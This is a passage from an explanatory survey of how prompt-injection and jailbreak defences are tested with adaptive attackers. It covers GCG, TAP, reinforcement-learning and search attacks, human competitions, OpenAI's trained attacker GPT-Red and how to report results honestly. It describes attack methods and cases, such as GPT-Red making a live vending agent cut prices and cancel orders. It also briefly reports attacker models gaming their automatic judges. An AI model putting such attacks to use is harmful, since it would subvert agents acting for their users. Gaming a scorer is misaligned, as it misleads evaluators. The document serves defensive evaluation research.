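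TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), which Mehrotra and colleagues published later that year, only needs to send queries to the target. An attacker model writes several versions of an attack, an evaluator model scores the target's replies, and the attacker revises the best versions in the next round.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted both methods to prompt injection and compared them on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, the best version of TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and the best version of GCG 24.1%. GCG did at least as well when they replaced its gradients with random guesses (on part of the test, about 33% with random guesses and 25% with gradients). A low success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence of safety, at least for agents like these.

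The strength of an attack method also depends on the model that runs it. TAP's 45.2% success rate came from a version that writes one attack for many tasks, with GPT-5 as the attacker model. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the same version succeeded 10.7% of the time.

Earlier work had already shown that training a model against one attack does not necessarily protect it from others. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined a hand-designed prompt template with random search. They reached a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on many models, including R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to resist the GCG attack.

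According to Nasr and colleagues, defence papers still relied on two kinds of test. Some papers reused a fixed list of prompts that had worked against older models. Others ran a general-purpose optimiser such as GCG or TAP with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The 12 defences fall into four families. Prompting defences change the text around the input. Spotlighting marks which parts the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised prompt that is meant to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that block suspicious text.

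The last family of defences relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted material.

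Nasr and colleagues describe all their attackers as versions of one loop:

1. Propose candidate attacks.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that proposes them, and repeat.

The gradient attacker was GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that made five attempts per session and was given the system's reply and a score after each. It ran 32 sessions on every example, and training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely. It also received the section of each paper that explains how the defence works.

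In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, while another model scored the results from 1 to 10. A program kept good candidates of different kinds so that the search would not settle on one idea too early. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the attack it expected to work best against each defence. It used reinforcement learning against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and added the gradient attack for RPO. It tested the other eight defences with the search and the human competitors.

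The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack. It also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attacker evaded it every time. The model it protected then did the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

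The search and the human competitors both worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents. The table gives success rates on 80 of its scenarios, first for one fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo and then for the search. Meta-SecAlign is already a defended model, so its column shows the effect of adding another defence.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
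|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

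The paper compares the search's 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign with the roughly 2% that its designers had reported, but their figure covers the full benchmark. On the 80 scenarios used for the search, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time, so the like-for-like rise is from 5% to 96%. The paper also contrasts a rate "as low as 1%" for the two prompting defences with more than 95% under the search, but the 1% is for Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences had hardly passed even the fixed-attack test, letting through 28% and 21% of attacks.

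GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of a misleading test result. With no added defence, it resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search then found attacks that succeeded in three quarters of them.

Spotlighting reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. The difference may be partly luck, because the team ran the search only once per scenario and reports that results vary a lot between runs. The team expects a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

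PIGuard resisted the search best, although the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced ordinary performance by the same amount, but the search still succeeded 90% of the time, so blocking a lot of legitimate work doesn't by itself explain PIGuard's better result.

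### Adaptation or just more attempts?

The fixed attack was a single template, while the search had up to 800 queries, so some of the increase may come from repetition. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation by keeping the scenarios, attackers and defenders the same. The success rate was 0% to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker could adapt over 15 rounds. But 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success. A fairer control would be 15 attempts by an attacker that learns nothing between them.

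The MELON results show the effect of another part of adaptation, knowledge of the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker model knew exactly how MELON worked. Most of the successful attacks therefore didn't depend on that knowledge, but a test without it would have missed successful attacks in about a fifth of the scenarios.

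### Many people against one search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search broke 20 of them (69%). Each of the 29 was broken by at least one person.

This compares one run of one search method with up to about 500 people per scenario, where a success by any of them counted. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. The search would probably have done better with several fresh starts, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge.

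Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best broke 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The group result therefore isn't evidence that a typical person is better than the search, but it is still the relevant one for a system that thousands of strangers can attack.

The success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded on the PromptGuard challenge, compared with 9.3% on the same task without the filter. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Competitors won money for the shortest successful attack, so they had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of one that worked, which could raise the success rate.

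A later and much larger competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), collected 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that human red-teaming is close to saturation. But this was a fixed test, using attacks that people had written for other models. It doesn't show how well those people would do if they could adapt their attacks to the new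 models.

### When the automatic judge is wrong

Attackers that learn from a score can learn to exploit flaws in how it is produced. In the StruQ test, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score through repetition, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. On AgentDojo, a program checks whether the agent took the attacker's action, so those results depend less on a judge than the jailbreak results do.

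Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo's checks to measure how often a judge is wrong. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's first response and estimated whether the attack was working. It flagged every attack that succeeded, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked against Qwen3-4B, and 29.4% against GPT-5. Using its verdicts as the final score would have overstated the number of successes by factors of about 1.9 and 3.4.

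The judge's overall accuracy does not show this. It was higher for GPT-5 (85.9%) than for Qwen3-4B (53.1%), mainly because most attacks on GPT-5 fail and each failure the judge recognises counts as a correct answer.

Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to guide TAP. When the judge wrongly rates failed attacks as successful, TAP uses up its budget improving attacks that don't work, so the measured success rate is probably too low and the system can look stronger than it is. The same errors can make a system look weaker than it is when the judge scores the final results.

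A judge validated on ordinary text can still be unreliable when it scores answers produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels and finds that they become less reliable on the distorted answers that some attacks produce, and on models other than the one used to validate them. Individual judges' scores have no consistent connection with human assessments.

### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

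The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* knew the user's task and could see how the agent responded, and the search also received the filters' confidence scores. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant normally has none of this information. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that a few days of computing time isn't a meaningful barrier.

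The reported query counts weaken the objection that these attacks take too many queries. The median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 14 queries with either prompting defence and 13 with no defence. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out failed searches, but they show that many successful ones took few queries. The objection about access is stronger, although a real attacker can often practise on their own account with the same product.

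Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. For example, the 100% rate for Circuit Breakers can't be compared directly with the 71% rate for PIGuard. The eight defences in the table can be compared more fairly, since they faced the same search on almost the same scenarios.

Another objection, which the paper accepts, is that filters still stop casual attackers, but the table supports this for only some filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%.

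Nasr and colleagues leave out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material. They say attacks on these defences would be bound to fail in most of the paper's scenarios, and that a proper test needs tasks where the agent must act on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems, which control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defence's rules and optimises against them, and the evaluator also records how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user for approval.

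### Defences that faced adaptive attackers from the start

A later version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) cites the search attack and accepts the result, stating that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". In the paper's own tests on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against the 70B model 0.5% of the time, while GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. The training did help, since GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model.

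He, Wang and colleagues retested seven of the 12 defences on small models. They also included adaptive attacks in the main test of their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each existing defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of that gap may be due to the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the team had picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them.

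Six adaptive attacks on RETA, each tried on 40 cases, succeeded 2.92% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 7.5% of the time. That average represents only seven successes in 240 attempts. If each success was on a different case, an attacker who tried all six attacks would break 17.5% of the cases.

The attackers were also fairly weak. Their average success rate against the undefended Qwen3-4B was only 32.1%, even on cases chosen for being vulnerable, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search broke at least 75% of scenarios on every undefended model they tested. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. RETA clearly improved on the defences tested beside it, but its performance against a stronger search is unknown.

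*CounterSteer* (2026) presents a defence that alters a model's internal activity. It reports an adaptive test that tried 24 versions of an attack on each of 18 samples. By one way of counting, at least one version succeeded on three of the 18 samples. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 6% to 39%, which is too wide to distinguish a good defence from a mediocre one.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, reports that an optimising attacker called PISmith had almost no successes against it. In most of the tests, the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

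The defence that held up best had a much narrower task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret in an answer is far easier than deciding whether an agent's action is what the user wanted.

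Developers often can't use the strongest published attackers because, as Kurakin and colleagues write, most research teams withhold both their code and their attacker models over concerns about misuse. The one open adaptive attack Kurakin's team could run broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 with only 25 queries per scenario.

That attacker is a group of 16 language-model agents, in eight teams of two, that share notes and their best results. Each agent can test 20 attacks per scenario, for a total of 320. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless but unrelated action, so a model can't pass just by recognising something dangerous.

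Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash broke none of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, though 3.8 Flash broke about 1% in a second set of results. Agents running on Argon itself broke 13% within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. A developer with only the three weaker attackers would have reported that Argon resisted every attack.

Even the strongest attacker did much better when it could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents broke 66% of scenarios within 150 queries using a fixed list of strategies. They broke 95% when they started with an empty list and added to it after each success. The team switched off Google's protections outside the model for these tests, so the figures apply to the models, not the products built on them.

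## Can a purpose-built red-teaming model serve as the yardstick?

If an attack gets stronger when a better model runs it, a developer could train the strongest attacking model it can and test every release against it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early step, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in one product, a browser agent. In a much more ambitious effort, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to break other language models, mainly by prompt injection. The training took about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

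### What GPT-Red can see and change

In each scenario, GPT-Red can change either one tool result, such as a web page or email that an AI agent reads, or a few ordinary files. It cannot change privileged material such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original contents of whatever it replaces. It also has a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data or delete a directory.

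Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the model it is attacking, which Wallace and colleagues call the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, comments from automatic judges, and often the probabilities of the tokens the defender wrote. It can then revise the draft or write a program that tests many variants at once. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising an attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts, especially when there were many queries.

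Programs and language-model judges check every attack, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. Some attackers still found loopholes, often by exploiting ambiguous rules. For example, an innocent request could lead the defender to break a rule as the grader interpreted it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), later tests used improved grading to remove such ambiguities.

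### Training the attacker and defenders together

In Go, self-play means that one program plays both sides. Here the attacker and the defenders are separate models with different rewards, and they train at the same time:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
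3. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender carry on with the task.
4. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. Both models are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The reward for finishing the task matters because a defender could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

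Wallace and colleagues studied this process in smaller experiments. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every saved version of the defender, so there was little sign of the cycling that self-play can produce in games like rock-paper-scissors. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test drafts.

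### Comparisons with people and with GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios in an internal copy of the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Without any special training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

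The human figure may not measure the same thing. In the original competition, people submitted 67,634 attacks to the judges, and 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. Those totals cover 13 models, so the match with OpenAI's 13% for GPT-5.1 may be a coincidence. But Wallace and colleagues also describe the measure as an average attack success rate, which suggests that 13% is the share of human attacks that worked. If so, people did not necessarily fail in 87% of the scenarios, because between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and one success is enough to expose a weakness.

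People also worked under different conditions from GPT-Red. They had varying experience, chose which scenarios to spend time on, and made only about four attempts for each attack they submitted. In most scenarios, their attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user. If GPT-Red's attacks only had to cause the harmful action, its task was easier. The comparison is good evidence that one run of GPT-Red is more likely to break a given scenario than one attack by a typical competitor, but much weaker evidence that GPT-Red finds everything a large group of people would find.

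Wallace and colleagues also write that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. GPT-Red receives its scenario, its goal and the place where its text will appear, while a human attacker can look for another way to attack the system.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside the competition. In one test, it attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, took orders over Slack and set prices. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation of it. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The test showed that at least some attacks developed in simulation work on a live system, although this simulation closely matched the real one.

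Another test used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained for red-teaming, each ran three times and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. An evaluator who used only the easier tasks would have concluded that the special training made no difference.

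### A specialist may be the stronger attacker

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training against several defenders with different strengths, which encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tested whether attacks that worked on one defender also worked on the other eight. They often did not. Wallace and colleagues count this as a success, because the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

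For a tester, the same result suggests that reusing old attacks is not enough, because a new model may resist every attack that worked on its predecessors and still have weaknesses of its own. GPT-Red therefore needs access to each new model while it searches for attacks.

Training against several defenders may also make GPT-Red a weaker attacker against any one of them. Wallace and colleagues report, without giving figures, that attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that one and did worse against others. If an evaluator has one frozen system to test, an attacker trained against that system might do more harm than GPT-Red, even though GPT-Red is the better general attacker.

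### Testing GPT-5.6 with the attacker that helped train it

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with GPT-Red. To keep the test from rewarding memorisation, Wallace and colleagues held some material out of training. They ranked a set of attacks by how often each worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks.

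GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on every held-out set and 89% on its best set. Some of the attacks counted as successes may have been graded wrongly, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise and ambiguity in the tests can stop any model from reaching 100%.

Because the test sets were held out, GPT-5.6 could not have memorised the answers, and testing on the stronger attacks makes it harder to score well by resisting only easy ones. The held-out coding results also show that some of the training carried over to a new kind of task. But GPT-Red produced both the training and test attacks, so if it never tries a certain method, that method will probably be missing from both sets.

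Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red write new attacks against the finished GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios and let it test drafts. Its success rate was below 4%. This is a better test than replaying stored attacks because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6's replies. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. Existing Go attackers were in the same position when they failed against a retrained KataGo, and further training produced attackers that won. GPT-Red may be missing fewer weaknesses than they did, because it can change its approach during a test and they could not do so in the same way. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would help measure how many it misses.

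GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 and 4% against GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable. The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke, while the 4% is an average over attempts, which the system card defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. If GPT-Red failed with 24 drafts in every scenario and succeeded with the 25th, its average success rate would be 4%, even though it had broken every scenario.

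### Replaying old human attacks

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 competition; the one apparent success was a grading error. Like the replays of the same attacks on Gemini models, these replays show whether a model still has the weaknesses those attacks exploited, but not what the same people would have done after seeing its replies.

Participants in the original competition showed little sign of running out of attacks. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some of the later successes may have been small variations on earlier ones, since Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. Still, a replay includes only the attacks found before the competition ended.

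### Another benchmark gives another ranking

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, tested GPT-5.6 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic reports the results of OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red. Sol is the most capable of GPT-5.6's three versions, and Luna is the cheapest.

| Model | GPT-Red, average over attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
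|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is slightly more robust than Sol against GPT-Red, but the Gray Swan attacks break Luna more than twice as often as Sol. The number of attempts doesn't explain this reversal. The Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time on a single attempt. Against Luna, they succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, which requires a single-attempt rate of at least 3.8% if attempts on the same scenario are independent.

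The benchmark also shows almost no progress between GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, each new model was more robust than the last, up to GPT-5.6. One explanation is that all three versions of GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, which hid differences that other attacks still expose. But the two tests also used different scenarios and may have allowed the models different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic also chose to publish a benchmark on which its own model came first, with 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Gray Swan result is not necessarily the correct one, but it shows that a large improvement against GPT-Red may not carry over to other tests.

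The ranking of Anthropic's models also changes between tests. Opus 5 failed less often than the smaller Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark (2.0% against 5.9%). The Decoder reports the opposite order in browser tests without extra safeguards (3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5).

### Where outside testers got through

The GPT-5.6 system card describes a more direct comparison between automated search and human testers. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. The card doesn't credit this search to GPT-Red, which has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection.

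OpenAI measured the best jailbreak it found by counting how many cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with it. With the blocking safeguards off, the attacker completed 83.0%, almost the same as the model achieved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%. The figure for this same jailbreak fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections to fix it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards over several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that an ordinary attacker lacks, including the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning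 of the model that monitors conversations, so their results don't show how quickly an ordinary attacker would succeed. Still, they found serious weaknesses that remained after a very large automated search and the fixes that followed it.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested Astra against known jailbreaks and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest internal attackers. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Updating the attackers makes the test less likely to become outdated, but the attackers and tests are still the developer's own.

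### How the laboratories choose their attackers

OpenAI changed its published tests quickly. VentureBeat pointed out that the card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covered only known injection attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. By July, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 100% on that test, so it could no longer distinguish between the best models. On a harder set of stored attacks, Sol resisted 91.0% and Terra 94.6%. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results in August. It also gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to look for jailbreaks, and says it fixed everything they found before release.

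Anthropic has relied more on attackers from outside the company. According to VentureBeat, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, in campaigns of up to 200 attempts. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic also covers external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis quote the Claude Opus 5.5 card's warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

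Anthropic also reports results with and without the safeguards around a model. In the browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure is more useful for judging the model, and the second for judging the product that people use.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, so it can compare models under the same attacks. Google's Gemini 4 report gives results for budgets of 150 attempts. For its Workspace products, Google also uses human red teams and programmes that collect attacks from outside the company.

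These choices make the published scores hard to compare, partly because the laboratories count attempts differently. Other laboratories cannot get comparable scores by running GPT-Red on their own models, because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent misuse. Even if they could, GPT-Red might be better at finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which it trained against, than in Claude or Gemini models.

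An attacker from another company doesn't fully solve the problem of training and testing on the same attacks either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped with the Gray Swan competition, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. A model trained on those attacks may do better on Gray Swan's later tests than against an unfamiliar attacker. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every few months with new scenarios and the latest models, which would let people search for weaknesses that earlier attacks missed.

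## What may an evaluator conclude, and what would support a stronger claim?

The test results that AI companies publish are mostly percentages, and people can read the same percentage as a modest claim or a bold one. After running a trained attacker against a system, an evaluator might want to make any of these claims, which run from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

1. The system can fail.
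2. This attacker, with this access and budget, did not break it.
3. Attackers that this training procedure produces, at this cost, seldom break it.
4. No attacker in the class can break it.

A single failure shows that the system can fail, once the evaluator has checked that the attacker stayed within its permitted access and that the judge was right to find harm.

An evaluator needs an accurate record of the test to claim that a particular attacker did not break the system. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this claim a descriptive statement, because it summarises what happened. It stays true whatever later attackers achieve. Saying that the system is safe, or safer than another, generalises beyond the test and adds a judgement about what safety means.

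Supporting a claim about a training procedure takes many complete training runs. The evaluator decides what counts as breaking the frozen system, then trains each attacker against it from scratch. Each run counts as one trial. If 30 independent runs all fail, the 95% upper limit on the procedure's success rate is 9.5%, and 59 failed runs bring it just below 5%. Playing a million more games with one of those attackers would not lower the limit. In Go, one successful attacker needed 293 GPU-days of extra training, and 59 runs of that length would take about 17,000. Even if the true rate were 5%, an opponent who could complete 20 runs would have a 64% chance of producing at least one successful attacker.

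A trained attacker's score is only a lower bound on the worst case, so no amount of testing can show that every attacker in a large class would fail. Showing this requires an exact calculation, a proof, or a design that makes the harm impossible.

Two international reviews set similar limits on what an evaluator may conclude. Bengio and colleagues write that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when testers have little access or few resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. It concludes that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about the worst case.

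### Correcting an overstated test report

Here is an invented report on an office assistant called Clerk 4. The words in italics go beyond the evidence.

> The company tested Clerk 4 against a state-of-the-art trained attacker in 400 prompt-injection scenarios. The attacker succeeded in two (0.5%), compared with 20 (5%) against Clerk 3. Clerk 4 is therefore *robust to prompt injection*. *Even in the worst case, it fails only 0.5% of the time*, and *less capable attackers would do less harm*. It is *ten times as safe as Clerk 3*.

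Suppose the test records also show that the company trained the attacker against Clerk 3 and reused it without further training. The attacker could rewrite one incoming email per scenario, saw Clerk's final reply and had 25 attempts. All the scenarios were office tasks in English, and Clerk's usual filters were on. A program checked whether Clerk had carried out the forbidden action.

The 0.5% is this attacker's result, and an attacker trained against Clerk 4 might do much better. The remark about less capable attackers assumes that this one was close to the strongest possible. The comparison with Clerk 3 is lopsided, because the attacker had learned Clerk 3's weaknesses and never had a chance to learn Clerk 4's. A fair version would be:

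> An attacker trained against Clerk 3, and not retrained against Clerk 4, could rewrite one incoming email and make up to 25 attempts in each of 400 English-language office scenarios. With the usual filters on, it made Clerk 4 take a forbidden action in two scenarios (0.5%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.8%). It had succeeded in 20 of the same scenarios against Clerk 3. Clerk 4 therefore resists this attacker better than Clerk 3 did, but hidden instructions can still make it take forbidden actions. The company has not yet tested an attacker trained against Clerk 4, one with more attempts, or one that uses anything other than email.

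The interval treats the 400 scenarios as a random sample of similar office tasks. If the company wrote them by hand to be difficult, the 0.5% describes only those scenarios.

The corrected version gives much of the information that the Singapore Consensus calls for in evaluation reports: the system version, its environment, the task, the method of provoking failures, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. It is longer and less impressive, but a reader can work out from it that the most important further test is to retrain the attacker against Clerk 4.

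It is less clear how often companies' safety frameworks require this detail. Bengio and colleagues summarise 12 developers' frameworks by the risks they cover, their risk levels and the safeguards each level triggers. The summary specifies no attacker or attempt budget, though the frameworks themselves may be more specific. The frameworks also typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, so a red-teaming result often has no stated number to meet.

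The frameworks also commonly call for an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A safety case that relies on red-teaming should include the attacker and its budget among its premises. Some reports on individual models already give part of this information. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic names the attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, and gives its success rate within one, ten and 100 attempts.

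### Planting known weaknesses

When an attacker finds nothing, an evaluator can check whether it would have found a weakness if there were one. The evaluator plants known weaknesses in copies of the system and runs the attacker on each copy. The share of planted weaknesses that the attacker finds is its recall.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a chance q that a system has a serious weakness, and the attacker's recall for such weaknesses is r. If the attacker finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the chance that the weakness is there falls to:

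q × (1 − r) / (1 − q × r)

If the chance that a model has the problem being tested for is initially 50%, a clean result from an attacker with 95% recall lowers it to about 5%, while a clean result from one with 45% recall lowers it only to 35%.

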